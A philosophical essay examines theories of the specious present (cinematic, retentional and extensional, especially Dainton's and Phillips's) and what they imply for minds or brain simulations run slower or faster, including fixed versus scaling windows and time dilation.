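# Theories of the specious present applied to slowed and sped-up minds

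## The specious present and what it means to slow a mind

The specious present is the brief stretch of time that people seem to experience as a whole. Most estimates put it between about 0.3 and 3 seconds. Someone who hears a short tune seems to hear each note give way to the next, without remembering the earlier note and working out that another has followed. The psychologist William James took the term from E. R. Clay and made it famous in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), and philosophers have argued ever since about how an experience could take in a stretch of time.

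Nearly all of that argument concerns ordinary human beings, but the resulting theories also have consequences for minds that run at other speeds. Suppose that everything in a mind took a thousand times as long as it does now, or a millionth as long. Would that mind still hear a tune as a tune, and would the tune feel as long to it as it does to a human listener? The most practical candidate is a program that reproduces the workings of a brain, since its operators could change its speed by changing the computer's clock rate. Whether such a program would be conscious is a separate dispute, and any claim about its experience assumes that it would be. Few philosophers have addressed the question of speed directly, so most answers are inferred from theories built for other purposes.

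### Why hearing a tune is puzzling

Strictly speaking, the present has no length, because anything with length has an earlier part that is already over. It is also natural to think that people perceive only what is present, and remember or expect the rest. Together, these claims imply that nobody perceives a movement or a melody, since both last longer than an instant.

*Rethinking the Specious Present* (Prosser 2017) quotes C. D. Broad's observation that seeing the second hand of a watch move is quite different from "seeing" that the hour hand has moved. The second hand visibly moves, but the observer can tell that the hour hand has moved only by comparing its position now with its position at an earlier look.

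Some philosophers accepted the conclusion anyway. Thomas Reid held in the eighteenth century that we cannot perceive succession with our senses, and H. A. Prichard argued in the twentieth that we cannot hear a sound, because at least part of it is over at the moment of hearing. Phillips (2014), in *The Temporal Structure of Experience*, traces both arguments to the assumption that anyone who is aware of a succession or a duration must be aware of it at a single moment. Izchak Miller named this assumption the principle of simultaneous awareness.

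The puzzle remains even though people have one experience after another, because awareness of succession takes more than a succession of experiences. James wrote that "a succession of feelings, in and of itself, is not a feeling of succession". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010) retells an illustration from the philosopher Barry Dainton. Five people stand in line beside a tennis court with their eyes shut, and each in turn opens them for an instant. Together they have five experiences in succession, but none of them sees anything move.

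### Three models of temporal consciousness

On the cinematic model, experience is just a run of snapshots, each static and with little or no duration, and people only seem to perceive change. Reid explained this appearance by appealing to memory. Philippe Chuard, the main defender of the view today, adds that neighbouring snapshots differ only slightly and that people fail to notice small gaps between them. Film shows that a brain can produce an experience of motion from static pictures, but viewers never experience the stills as stills, so it leaves open whether static *experiences* could add up to an experience of motion. Prosser proposes snapshots that each represent a single instant but include a velocity, so that an object can look to be moving at that instant. He points to the waterfall illusion, in which someone who looks away after staring at falling water sees a stationary scene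 drift, though nothing in it seems to change place. By his own account this doesn't cover abrupt changes, such as a light going from red to green (or, on the face of it, a step from one note to the next), so he proposes a separate mechanism for them.

Retentionalists accept the principle of simultaneous awareness and still think that people perceive change. They propose that an experience which is momentary, or much briefer than what it presents, can present a whole stretch of time. In Edmund Husserl's version, a listener who has reached the third note of a tune has a "primal impression" of that note, "retentions" of the first two, which present them as just past, and "protentions", which are directed at whatever comes next. Many recent retentionalists rely on the idea that experiences represent things. Just as the word "red" need not be red, an experience of a duration need not have that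 duration. Geoffrey Lee's *Subjective Duration* (2013) defends an "atomic" view, on which an experience may take some time to occur but has no shorter experiences as parts.

Extensionalists reject the principle. In 1897 William Stern called it a dogma and saw no reason why mental events that happen at different times could not form a single act of consciousness. On this model, the experience of a tune takes up time just as the tune does. The experience of the first note comes before the experience of the second, and both are parts of one experience. Dainton holds that co-consciousness, his name for the relation between experiences that a subject has together, joins the parts even when they are a moment apart. Ian Phillips argues for matching, the claim that an experience has the same temporal structure as the events it seems to present. He also thinks that rejecting the principle removes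 the old puzzle and leaves a plain question about how the timing of experience relates to the timing of what people experience.

Slowing a mind bears on that question because it changes how long the mind's experiences take. Miller described a second principle, "presentational concurrence", which holds that a content seems to occupy the same stretch of time as the act of presenting it. Extensionalists accept this principle, while retentionalists reject it. Stretching an experience from under a second to several minutes therefore seems to matter more for extensionalists. How much more depends on which durations the stretching affects.

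### Four durations and the starred second

Dainton separates four of them in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Specious Present*, using the example of a shooting star that is visible for a second or so:

- R, the duration of the event itself;
- T, the duration of the stimulus, which in this case is the time for which light from the meteor falls on the observer's retinas;
- O, the objective duration of the experience, as a clock would measure it;
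- S, the phenomenal duration of the experience, or how long it feels.

Usually R, T and O nearly agree. A violinist can rely on two notes of equal length sounding equally long. But the three can differ widely. A flash lasting a thousandth of a second can produce a visual experience lasting 100 to 400 milliseconds, which makes O at least a hundred times T. A stimulus also takes somewhere between 60 and 500 milliseconds to reach experience, but a lag by itself delays an experience without lengthening it.

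S is the awkward one. Dainton does not mean how long the subject *judges* the experience to be, since people can misjudge their own experiences and some animals may make no such judgements. Andreas Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, makes the same distinction with the example of a person who is in pain for six minutes but believes throughout that it has been no more than five, a belief that does not reduce the pain.

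Dainton uses "seconds*" as units of phenomenal duration, or how long an experience feels, to distinguish it from clock time. A minute spent waiting for a pan to boil may contain more than 60 seconds*. In a world like those Berkeley and Leibniz described, with minds but no physical things, there would be seconds* but no seconds. In ordinary life, the two units match closely enough that we don't need to distinguish them.

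On a retentional account, the experiencing still goes on for a clock time O, but at each moment within that time the subject has a complete spread of content with phenomenal duration S. S is controversial. Lee holds that only the brief atomic experiences have a built-in felt length, and that a longer episode has a felt length only in the sense that it seems, looking back, to have lasted that long.

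### How long the specious present lasts

Philosophers have been reluctant to say how long the specious present lasts, and those who give figures disagree. Galen Strawson puts it at around 0.3 seconds. Dainton suggested half a second or less in 2000, and Arstila (2023), in *Explanation in theories of the specious present*, says his later work gives a range of half a second to a second. Michael Lockwood thought a second or a second and a half more realistic. Dainton describes a rough way to estimate the length, in which people listen to a three-second burst of white noise and say how much of it they take in as a whole. If most answer "about half", the specious present is about a second and a half long.

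Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Vittorio Benussi arrived at 0.75 seconds by experiment, using a tachistoscope, a device that shows an image for a very short, controlled time. He wanted to find the longest stretch within which a person experiences change as a unit, which is also what the philosophers mean by the specious present. J. D. Mabbott traced the same number to followers of Wilhelm Wundt in the 1880s, who were looking instead for the interval that people estimate most accurately, and he reported that later attempts to reproduce their result had failed.

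Ernst Pöppel's estimate of 2 to 3 seconds has more evidence behind it, but of a different kind. People can reproduce the length of a sound or a light accurately up to about that limit and much less accurately beyond it. They hear the identical clicks of a metronome in groups that last about 2.5 seconds at most. When they look at a drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit, what they see switches roughly every 3 seconds. Dainton objects that none of this concerns the immediate experience of change. He proposes a test in which you clap three times, a second apart, and ask yourself at the third clap whether you are still directly aware of the first. He expects the answer to be no, and it would be odd to insist on yes.

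Some estimates are longer still. Paul Fraisse allowed the perceived present up to 5 seconds, with memory taking over after that, and James went as high as 12. Prosser thinks that writers who speak of several seconds usually mean a "psychological present" that belongs with short-term memory. The estimates range from 0.3 to 12 seconds partly because people were measuring different things. Some were measuring how much change fits into one experience, and others the span over which timing, grouping or memory works.

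The specious present also has a grain, the smallest gap at which people can distinguish two stimuli or tell their order. According to figures that Prosser collects, people can distinguish two stimuli about 20 milliseconds apart by sight, 10 by touch and only 2 or 3 by ear, but to tell which came first they need a gap of 20 to 40 milliseconds in every sense. If the specious present lasts 750 milliseconds and order becomes perceptible at 30, it has room for about 25 steps that a person could put in order.

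### Slowing everything by the same factor

Let x(t) be the state of a process t seconds after it starts. For a brain, that might be what every neuron is doing; for a program, the contents of the computer's memory. Slowing the process uniformly by a factor k gives a new process y, where

y(t) = x(t/k).

If the original process reaches a state after t seconds, the slowed process reaches it after kt seconds. With k = 2, a state that took three seconds to reach takes six, and with k = 1000 it takes fifty minutes. Values of k below 1 speed the process up, so k = 0.000001 makes it a million times faster.

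A little calculus shows what this demands. Suppose the original changes according to some rule dx/dt = F(x(t), u(t)), where u(t) is whatever comes in from outside. Differentiating y(t) = x(t/k) then gives

dy/dt = (1/k) · F(y(t), u(t/k)).

The factor 1/k in front means that every internal rate drops to 1/k of what it was, and the u(t/k) inside means that the input has to slow down by the same factor. If the outside world kept its usual pace, a mind with k = 1000 would receive a thousand times as much input per step of its own activity, and would go through quite different states. When a mind is uniformly slowed, its surroundings slow too, so there is no mismatch for it to notice. Mogensen similarly remarks that if time itself passed more slowly, we would slow down with it and presumably would not notice.

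Much stays the same after the change. Events keep their order, since kt grows whenever t grows. Ratios of durations stay the same because k cancels, so a note that was twice as long as its neighbour is still twice as long. Causal relations are also preserved, since each state still leads to the one it led to before, and altering an input would have the same effects, only later. Because making a judgement or giving a report is part of the process, the slowed mind makes every judgement the original made and gives every report in the same words.

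Slowing a mind changes how long things take in seconds, and with that every rate and frequency. In Dainton's terms, R, T and O are all k times what they were, but it is unclear whether S changes. The subject's reports would be the same either way, so they could not reveal a change in S. Dainton does not let judgement settle how long an experience feels, so on his view the question remains open. A philosopher who thought felt duration was just a matter of what the subject would judge could settle it at once.

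Pruss (2020) describes a game of *Asteroids* slowed by a factor of two, where drugs have slowed the player's brain to match. He notes that this does not require slowing the microphysics. The same is true of a computer. When its clock rate is lowered, the transistors switch as fast as before and then wait longer for the next tick. The formula y(t) = x(t/k) therefore holds for the sequence of computational states but not for the underlying voltages. This difference matters only if consciousness depends on the voltages.

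Mogensen describes a thought experiment in which only the speed of a computed mind changes. Probes record all the activity in the nervous system of a woman called Simone throughout her life, and after her death people run simulations from the recording at different clock speeds. The computations are identical on every run, but one run finishes in under an hour and another takes decades. He points out that the definition of a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) specifies the order of its configurations but not how long it spends in each. In a working version of the paper, Mogensen (2023) adds that a biological mind could also go through the same physical transitions at different speeds, though he finds such cases harder to imagine and describe.

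Mandik (2010), in *The Slow-switching Slowdown Showdown*, extends the slowdown to a whole planet. On Slow Earth almost everything takes a hundred times longer than it does on an otherwise similar planet, and Mandik asks what its inhabitants mean by "hour". If the meaning of a word depends partly on the speaker's surroundings, as many philosophers of language believe, then a resident of Slow Earth uses "hour" to mean a hundred of our hours. This slightly restricts the claim that slowing preserves every judgement. Slowing certainly preserves the words, but when a slowed mind says "that took a second", the statement may be true by its own slowed clock and false by a clock outside, and philosophers can disagree about which clock the speaker meant.

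### A three-note tune and two kinds of window

Suppose a tune has three notes, each lasting 0.25 seconds, and the listener's specious present lasts 0.75 seconds, which is Benussi's figure and lies towards the middle of the serious estimates. At ordinary speed, the tune exactly fills one specious present, and the listener hears it as a whole.

If everything is slowed a thousandfold, each note lasts 250 seconds and the tune takes twelve and a half minutes. The sound slows too, so an A at 440 vibrations a second now reaches the ear at 0.44 vibrations a second, far below anything a normal ear could pick up. The slowed ear handles it as the original ear handled the A, and the slowed listener, if asked, will name the same note. If the listener is a program, there need be no air or ear, only the same numbers arriving at a thousandth of the rate.

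Whether the tune still fits into one specious present depends on how the length of the specious present changes with k. There are two simple assumptions. Under a *fixed window*, the specious present lasts the same number of clock seconds however fast the mind runs. It is 0.75 seconds long at both k = 1 and k = 1000, but at k = 1000 it covers only 0.3 per cent of a single note. Under a *scaling window*, the specious present spans a set amount of the mind's own processing, so it lasts 0.75 × k clock seconds. At k = 1000 that is twelve and a half minutes, and the tune still fills it exactly. For a mind sped up a millionfold, the tune lasts 0.75 millionths of a second, so a fixed window could hold a million performances end to end, while a scaling window would still hold one.

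The estimates from human subjects cannot be used to decide between the two assumptions, because human brains all run at much the same speed, and at k = 1 the assumptions agree. The same is true of a remark by the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that each experience encompasses "a hundred milliseconds or so". It could be a claim about milliseconds or about how much a human brain does in that time. Lockwood thought that the window's clock length can vary even within one person. Drawing on work suggesting that bats can adjust the span over which their echolocation gathers information, he proposed that the human specious present shrinks in an emergency while its phenomenal duration stays the same. But in his cases the window changes while the outside world keeps its ordinary pace, and neither assumption was meant to cover such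 cases.

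## A tune heard by a mind run a thousand times slower

For an extensionalist, hearing the slowed tune takes as long as the tune does, so the experience lasts twelve and a half minutes. Barry Dainton's version of the view relies on co-consciousness, a relation that holds only over short periods. Its implications for a slowed mind therefore depend on whether those periods lengthen as the mind slows. Dainton's figures are for human beings, so readers have to infer the answer for slowed minds from his other views.

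### How overlapping experiences make a stream

Dainton takes it to be obvious that people experience change as immediately as shape or colour. His examples, which Shores (2013) quotes at length in *Ch. 5 of Dainton’s Stream of Consciousness*, include cases in which nothing changes. Someone listening to a tone of constant pitch and volume still hears it carry on from moment to moment. Dainton finds it hard to conceive of a sensation without this flow, and he doubts that the flow could come from memory. If a drug wiped out your memories of past experiences over the course of a day, starting with early childhood and ending with the last few seconds, you would be bewildered, but he thinks you would still hear sounds and see things move.

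Dainton's own explanation is that experiences a moment apart can be co-conscious, just as simultaneous ones can. A listener who hears C followed by D experiences the two together, as one giving way to the other. In humans, this relation spans "at most a second or so". Suppose the notes C, D and E come at a rate that lets her take in only two at once. Then C is co-conscious with D, and D with E, but C is not co-conscious with E, because C is too far in the past by the time E begins. The relation is therefore not transitive. Dainton compares the stream of consciousness to a chain, which holds together even though each link passes only through its neighbours.

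As an idealisation, let W be the length of the specious present in seconds, and suppose that two experiences in an unbroken stream are co-conscious whenever they are no more than W apart. If W is 0.75, the experience at 0.5 seconds is co-conscious with those at 0 and 1 second, but those two are not co-conscious with each other. Experiences ten seconds apart are not co-conscious either, but a chain of fourteen steps, each of 0.75 seconds or less, connects them.

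C. D. Broad's 1923 theory shows why it matters that neighbouring specious presents share parts. Broad held that each act of awareness is momentary but takes in a short stretch of time. One act takes in the notes C and D, a later one takes in D and E, and countless others fall in between. Many of these acts take in D, so the listener should hear it over and over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts J. D. Mabbott's reply that nothing in his experience confirmed such repetition.

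Dainton's remedy is to let the experiences themselves take time and overlap. *Sync-ing in the Stream of Experience* (Gallagher 2003) traces this idea to the philosopher John Foster. The experience of C-then-D and the experience of D-then-E share a single hearing of D, so the listener hears D once. The same arrangement gives the notes their order, since D follows C in one experience and precedes E in the other.

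A real stream of consciousness advances continuously rather than a note at a time, because a specious present starts at every moment and shares nearly all of its length with another that starts a few milliseconds later. Dainton also drops Broad's distinction between an act of awareness and its content, leaving only experiences, which flow by their own nature. He treats this flow as primitive, on a par with the unity of simultaneous experiences.

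Gallagher objects that the model makes brief sounds last too long. If a short tone comes at the very end of a two-second specious present but the listener experiences it throughout, she becomes aware of it two seconds before it sounds, and likewise stays aware of it for two seconds afterwards. By the same reasoning, a slowed mind with a twelve-minute specious present would hear a note twelve minutes early. But the objection assumes that whatever belongs to an extended experience fills the whole of it. Dainton can reply that the tone belongs to the experience but occupies only its last part.

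Another of Gallagher's objections is harder to answer. He finds no overlapping experiences when he listens to music, and he suspects that the overlaps are as much a theorist's construction as the Husserlian retentions that Dainton criticises. If he is right, we cannot learn by introspection how far the overlaps reach, even at ordinary speed.

Christoph Hoerl, himself a kind of extensionalist, thinks the theory can do without co-consciousness over time. In his view, it is enough to say that a single experience can span only so much. The Encyclopedia suggests a reply on Dainton's behalf. Someone who sees a traffic light turn from red to green has an earlier experience of red and a later experience of green. Unless something unites the two, she has one experience after another but no experience of the change. Both sides accept a limit on how much one experience can span, so both need to know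 what happens to that limit when a mind slows down.

### The tune on a fixed window

If the window is fixed, the specious present stays at 0.75 seconds while everything else stretches. The table below uses four values of k. "Normal processing" means the amount of activity an unslowed mind would complete in the same number of milliseconds.

| k | One note lasts | The tune lasts | Normal processing in a fixed window | Notes in a fixed window | Length of a scaling window |
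|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 s | 0.75 s | 750 ms | 3 | 0.75 s |
| 3 | 0.75 s | 2.25 s | 250 ms | 1 | 2.25 s |
| 25 | 6.25 s | 18.75 s | 30 ms | 0.12 | 18.75 s |
| 1000 | 250 s | 12.5 min | 0.75 ms | 0.003 | 12.5 min |

At k = 1000 the chain is still unbroken, because each phase of the experience is co-conscious with the phases up to 0.75 seconds on either side, and a thousand such steps lead from the start of the tune to its end. By Dainton's standard the listener has one continuous stream of consciousness for the whole twelve and a half minutes. But the opening and closing notes are now hundreds of seconds apart, and the listener never hears them, or any sizeable portions of them, together in one experience.

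Some of these short presents straddle the boundary between two notes, but they contain very little of either note. If an ordinary brain needs about 30 milliseconds of processing to register the order of two notes, the slowed brain needs thirty seconds, and the window lasts only three-quarters of a second. A defender of the fixed window could reply that experience jumps from one note to the next in an instant, and that the listener directly experiences each jump. The two jumps would still be 250 seconds apart, and no single experience would contain the whole middle note, so she would not hear the tune's rhythm.

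"Unified" therefore has two senses, which are easy to confuse at ordinary speed. A *stream* is unified if an unbroken chain of co-consciousness runs through it, while a *single experience* is unified if all its parts are co-conscious with one another. If the window of the specious present has a fixed length in clock time, slowing the mind leaves the stream unified but shrinks what a single experience can hold, until no single experience can hold a tune.

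The slowed listener's experience differs from that of an ordinary person sitting through three very long drones. Neither hears the tune as a whole, but the ordinary person has over four minutes per note in which to get bored and wonder when it will end. The slowed listener gets through only a quarter of a second's worth of thinking during each note. Her memory works as it did before, so she will know afterwards that three notes sounded, and in what order. She keeps her memory but loses the direct experience of change, which in a way makes her the opposite of Dainton's drugged subject, who loses all memory and goes on experiencing change.

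Even the survival of the chain depends on whether consciousness has gaps, which is disputed. Galen Strawson says that his own consciousness keeps lapsing and restarting, in "a series of comings to". Dainton answers that thoughts may come and go, but they do so against a constant background of bodily feeling, mood and perception, in which he finds no breaks. The disagreement matters more for a slowed mind than for us, because a lapse of a fiftieth of a second would last twenty seconds at k = 1000, far too long for a reach of 0.75 seconds to bridge. If Strawson is right about the lapses, a fixed window leaves the slowed mind with disconnected fragments instead of a stream.

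Dainton also relies on stream unity elsewhere. In *Introduction*, his preface to a journal issue on the technological singularity, Awret (2012) reports that Dainton favours a "continuity of consciousness" approach to personal identity. If the window is fixed, that approach implies that the same subject lasts through all three notes but never hears them as a tune.

### The tune on a scaling window

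If the window scales, W becomes kW. Two experiences that were d seconds apart are now kd seconds apart, and kd ≤ kW exactly when d ≤ W. So the same pairs of experiences are co-conscious, the same specious presents overlap in the same proportions, and the tune fills one present of twelve and a half minutes. If the window stays at W, only experiences that were originally within W/k of each other remain co-conscious. At k = 1000, W/k is 0.75 milliseconds.

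If the window scales with the slowdown, nothing the listener feels need change. The slowing also creates no mismatch between the experience and its object, because the slowed tune really lasts twelve and a half minutes. Extensionalists who want experience to keep pace with the events it presents can therefore have that at any k.

It is uncertain how long the tune would *feel*. Gallagher notes that Dainton, following Foster, thinks the common time of awareness and content can be matched to objective time. This could be read to mean that each second of clock time adds a second of felt time. The slowed listener would then hear the tune as a whole, with its rhythm intact, but it would feel 750 seconds long. Dainton's remark does not require this reading, since clock time and felt time agree at ordinary speed anyway. The reading also assumes that a stream of experience has a felt length of its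 own.

### What could set the length of the window

If co-consciousness is primitive, and nothing more basic explains why the hearing of C and the hearing of D belong together, then nothing in the relation explains why it spans half a second and not half an hour. Dainton's method doesn't help either. In *Stream of Consciousness* (2000) he relies on introspection alone, on the ground that we have no other access yet to the structures he is interested in, but people have only introspected at normal speed (k = 1).

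A law of nature could fix the length of the specious present in seconds. The law would be brute, but any theory that treats consciousness as basic will need some brute laws. It would also have to allow for variation. The Encyclopedia warns against assuming that the specious present has the same length for every sense and every person, even if the differences are probably small. William James and Mabbott both worried about this. Gallagher explains that if sight and hearing have different spans, a ballet's music ought to seem out of step with the dancers. A law that gave all experience the same span would be wrong if the spans differ at all. Giving each sense its own number would make the law begin to look like a description of how each sensory system works.

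The alternative is that the underlying process sets the length of the specious present. Gerardo Viera, whose work the Encyclopedia discusses, points to models of timing in which the brain has no separate clock for very short intervals. The developing state of the neural process itself carries the information about elapsed time, as the spread of ripples on a lake shows how long ago a pebble fell in. Viera suggests that if a process like this gives rise to an experience, the phases of the experience will line up with the phases of the process. He is writing about human beings, but his suggestion implies that if the process takes a thousand times as long, so does the experience, and the specious present lengthens by the same factor.

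Viera also reports that the brain seems to use different mechanisms on different timescales. Magnetic stimulation of the frontal cortex impairs timing in the range of seconds, and stimulation of the cerebellum impairs it in the range of milliseconds. This makes it hard to say which mechanism sets the length of the specious present. With uniform slowing we don't need to know, because every mechanism slows by the same factor.

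A third possibility uses seconds\*, Dainton's units of felt duration. He says that estimates of the specious present can charitably be read as referring to both seconds and seconds\*. If the real limit is on felt length, the window is 0.75 seconds\* at every k. Its length on a clock then depends on how seconds\* relate to processing, so we still have to choose between fixed and scaling windows.

### What Dainton says about simulated minds

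In *Innocence Lost*, Dainton (2002) asks whether we might be living in a simulation, and considers the possibility of a stream of consciousness generated by software. His doubts about computed minds don't concern their speed. He rejects functionalism, the view that having a mind is just a matter of having the right causal organisation, because he thinks it leaves out how experience feels. Without functionalism, he says, there is "no guarantee whatsoever" that a computer simulation of a human mind would be conscious. If materialism is true, he thinks conscious silicon is possible but probably a remote prospect.

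Dainton discusses David Chalmers's theory, on which brain simulations would be conscious. Chalmers holds that experience is not physical, but that laws of nature tie it to functional organisation, so any two systems with the same fine-grained organisation have the same kind of experience. Dainton accepts that, on this theory, a simulation of your brain would produce a stream of consciousness indistinguishable from yours. Whether the principle applies to a slowed simulation depends on what counts as organisation. If organisation includes only which states lead to which, the slowed program has the same organisation and therefore the same experience, so its specious present must span proportionally more clock time. If it also includes how many milliseconds each step takes, the principle doesn't cover the slowed program.

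One passage hints at how Dainton thinks about speed. He quotes Nick Bostrom's estimate that a planet-sized computer could simulate the entire mental history of humankind in less than a ten-millionth of a second. If the specious present had a fixed length of half a second, all of that history would fit within a tiny fraction of one present, which would be a strong objection to the idea of such a simulation. Dainton instead questions whether the simulations would be conscious. Later in the paper he describes the inhabitants of a simulated history as living through thousands of "(subjective)" years, which fits a scaling window better than a fixed one. This is weak evidence, because he was examining the consequences of other people's scenario and wasn't setting out a view about the specious present.

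Dainton's later paper, *On Singularities and Simulations* (2012), is mainly about uploading, personal identity and the chance that we are already simulated, by Awret's account. Dainton also argues there that the right computation is not enough for a simulated universe to contain real space, because the underlying processes must also stand in the right spatial arrangement. Someone could similarly argue that an experience of succession requires processes that really do succeed one another. A slowed computer meets this requirement, since its states occur in the same order and proportions as before, and only the scale is different. To get a fixed window, Dainton would have to add that experience depends on the scale as well.

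### Slowing the mind a little at a time

Suppose an operator slows a conscious program in small steps while the tune plays repeatedly, raising the slowdown factor k to 1.1, then 1.2, and so on. The inputs slow by the same factor, so the program goes through the same states each time. Whenever it describes what it heard, it reports three notes, each giving way to the next.

If the window is fixed, the program's experience changes as k rises. By k = 3 there is room for only one note at a time. At about k = 25 the window holds 30 milliseconds of normal processing, which is roughly the threshold for perceiving succession. Beyond that point the program no longer directly experiences one thing following another, but it still believes that it does and says so in the same confident words. The figure of 25 depends on the estimates used. A specious present of 0.3 seconds would lower it to 10, and one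 of 3 seconds would raise it to 100. The results are worse for the briefest experience a person can have, which laboratory studies listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy put at 25 to 240 milliseconds. On those figures, a fixed window starts to hold less processing than the briefest experience requires somewhere between k = 3 and k = 30.

Philosophers who find this result incredible can conclude that the window is not fixed. Their argument resembles Chalmers's argument for functionalism from gradual uploading, in which a computer takes over a brain's work piece by piece. In the slowed mind, the parts and their connections stay the same and only the speed changes.

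A defender of the fixed window could reply that Dainton already allows a gap between felt and judged duration, and that there could be a similar gap between felt and judged succession. The defender could add that it is coherent to suppose people are wrong about perceiving change. On Philippe Chuard's snapshot view, all of us are already wrong about this, and a fixed window would put the slowed program in the same position.

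But the slowed program has no malfunction that would explain the mistake. The patient known as L.M. lost most of her ability to see motion, a condition that researchers associate with damage to one visual area of the brain. Tea looked frozen to her as she poured it, and she couldn't tell when to stop. She left rooms where people were walking about, because they would be "suddenly here or there" without her having seen them move. Her loss showed in what she did and said, whereas the slowed program would pour its slowed tea without trouble and say that it had watched the level rise.

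This mistake would be a particular problem for Dainton. He argues from introspection that we experience change directly, but the slowed program introspects exactly as we do and reaches the same conclusion. If its conclusion is false, we need some reason to trust ours. Dainton could answer that an ordinary listener believes she hears succession *because* she hears it, which is not true of the slowed program. But the same steps produce the belief in both cases, and in the slowed program they do so without any experience of succession, so it is hard to see what the experience contributes to the belief at ordinary speed. Some dualists accept that experience makes no difference to what people believe or say about it, but Dainton can hardly agree while using such beliefs as his evidence.

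Dainton's white-noise method for measuring the specious present leads to a similar difficulty. Suppose a listener says she hears "about half" of a three-second burst as a whole. If she is slowed a thousandfold and the burst is stretched to match, it lasts fifty minutes. She still answers "about half", so the method gives her a specious present of twenty-five minutes. The measurement scales with k at every speed. A defender of the fixed window can reply that the method is reliable only for people in a normal state, which is how Dainton describes them. But the slowed listener is in her normal state in every respect except speed, and whether speed matters is the point in dispute.

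If the window scales with the slowdown, a specious present at k = 1,000,000,000 lasts about twenty-four years. It sounds strange to say that experiences two decades apart belong together as directly as two neighbouring notes do for us. Dainton calls co-consciousness over time "a very short-term affair". A defender of the scaling window can reply that twenty-four years is a short time for such a mind, since it gets through only three-quarters of a second's worth of activity in them, and that the causal links between the earlier and later phases are the same ones that join two notes in an ordinary listener. The claim may sound strange because we imagine someone watching the machine at ordinary speed, for whom twenty-four years is a long time.

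The defender of the fixed window might also complain that the argument compares the wrong moments. Mogensen points out that before we can say that two runs of a simulation are indistinguishable from the inside, we have to decide which moments of one correspond to which moments of the other. The runs differ greatly if we match moments by the clock, but they are alike if we match them by stages of the computation. He thinks either choice begs the question of which kind of duration matters. The argument from gradual slowing doesn't depend on this choice, because it concerns only whether the slowed program's belief that it hears one note following another is true when the program holds it.

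None of this proves that the window scales, but a fixed window is harder to defend on Dainton's principles. It requires a brute law setting the window's length in seconds, which his introspective method could never support, and it makes introspection unreliable about the feature of experience he uses it to establish.

### A brain that slows along with its clocks

Relativity provides a case in which a human brain slows down without anyone altering it. According to clocks on Earth, every process aboard a fast spacecraft takes longer than usual by a factor of

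1/√(1 − v²/c²),

where v is the craft's speed and c is the speed of light. At 99.92 per cent of the speed of light the factor is 25. By Earth's clocks, then, a traveller who listens to the three-note tune at that speed takes 18.75 seconds to hear it.

If the specious present lasted 0.75 seconds by Earth's clocks, this traveller would be at the point where direct experience of succession disappears. That cannot be right, because whether someone hears one note give way to another surely doesn't depend on how an observer is moving. The physics is symmetrical, so she may treat herself as being at rest, and by her clocks the brains of listeners on Earth run 25 times too slowly. Those listeners would lose the experience of succession if the window were fixed by her seconds, but keep it if the window were fixed by Earth's.

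So a fixed window has to be measured in a particular observer's seconds. The natural choice is the listener's *proper time*, the time that an ideal clock would record if it travelled with her. Mogensen uses proper time in the same way to specify the objective duration of a pain, since all observers agree on what the sufferer's own clock would show. By that measure the traveller's brain isn't slow. Her watch has slowed together with her neurons, so the tune takes 0.75 seconds by her watch and exactly fills one specious present. The fixed window and the scaling window give the same result for her, as they do for a listener at home.

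The theories disagree about the slowed computer because a watch on the desk beside it has not slowed. At k = 1000 the watch counts off 750 seconds while the tune plays, and observers moving at any speed agree that it does. The slowdown is a physical fact about how the program's steps compare with everything else in the room, and a law about consciousness could depend on a fact of that kind. Radioactive decay works this way. By clocks on Earth, unstable particles moving close to the speed of light last longer before they decay, but lowering a computer's clock rate does not change the half-life of a radioactive sample next to it. Similarly, if a law set the specious present at 0.75 seconds of proper time, a traveller moving close to the speed of light would experience the tune as usual, but the slowed computer would not experience the tune. So we can't infer that slowing a computer is harmless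 to its experience from the fact that time dilation is harmless to ours.

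## A one-second fall that seems to last much longer

Ian Phillips reaches extensionalism without positing a primitive relation of co-consciousness. He starts from the fact that experiences, like the events people perceive, last for a time and follow one another, although nobody thinks that seeing a tomato is itself red and round. If you hear a singer hold a long note and then ask yourself how long your hearing of it lasted, the natural answer is as long as the note seemed to last.

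Phillips calls the resulting position the naive view. He holds that, when all goes well, a stream of consciousness takes on the temporal structure of the events perceived. In an illusion it is as if this had happened, so if two flashes seem to come in the wrong order, the experiences of them also come in that order. Matching therefore holds in both cases, but only for the temporal properties that experience presents. When two clicks come too close together for a listener to tell which was first, her experience does not take on their order.

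Geoffrey Lee criticises a similar-sounding "cinematic view" (not the snapshot model of that name), on which an experience presents a duration *because of* its own layout in time. Phillips replies that his explanation runs in the opposite direction, with the events partly determining the layout of the experience.

On Lee's cinematic view, slowing a mind stretches what gives an experience its temporal content, so the slowed tune should feel longer. On the naive view, the experience is long because the slowed tune is long, and how long it feels depends on what people perceive about durations. If they perceive durations in something like seconds, the slowed tune should again seem a thousand times as long, but it need not if they perceive only how durations compare. Phillips thinks they perceive only how durations compare, and his main argument for this involves people who thought they were about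 to die.

### The climber

Phillips (2013), in *Perceiving the Passing of Time*, imagines a climber who falls from a rock face and hits the ground one second later. She reports that the fall seemed to last much longer, say ten seconds. If she perceived it as lasting ten seconds, matching requires that her experience of it also lasted ten seconds, nine of them after she hit the ground. Yet even if the impact knocked her out at once, it seems possible that she experienced the fall just as she later describes it.

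The duration that the climber perceives would be ten times the duration of her fall, whether we call it ten seconds or three heleks (a Hebrew unit of 3⅓ seconds). This mismatch would remain even if, as Christopher Peacocke holds, people perceive lengths and durations without perceiving them in any unit. For example, you can see how wide a table is without seeing its width in inches.

Phillips instead gives up the assumption that she perceives an absolute duration. He says people perceive only relative durations, partly in relation to their own thinking, imagining and remembering, which go on alongside perception throughout waking life. He needs this inner standard because survivors say that *everything* around them slowed down, which can't be explained by comparing perceived events with one another. Comparing the fall with the moments just before it wouldn't work either, because Matching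 would then require the experience of the fall to outlast the experience of an equally long event just before it.

Suppose the climber normally has two thoughts a second but has twenty during the one-second fall. She perceives the fall as lasting as long as twenty thoughts. Matching requires her experience to last that long too, and it does, because the experience and the twenty thoughts both took one second. Her experience of the fall therefore doesn't have to continue after the impact. She isn't under an illusion, although she would be wrong to conclude that the fall took ten seconds. Phillips allows illusions of relative duration in other cases. A lightning strike lasts about 50 microseconds, but it may seem to last about as long as a heartbeat because its visual effect persists.

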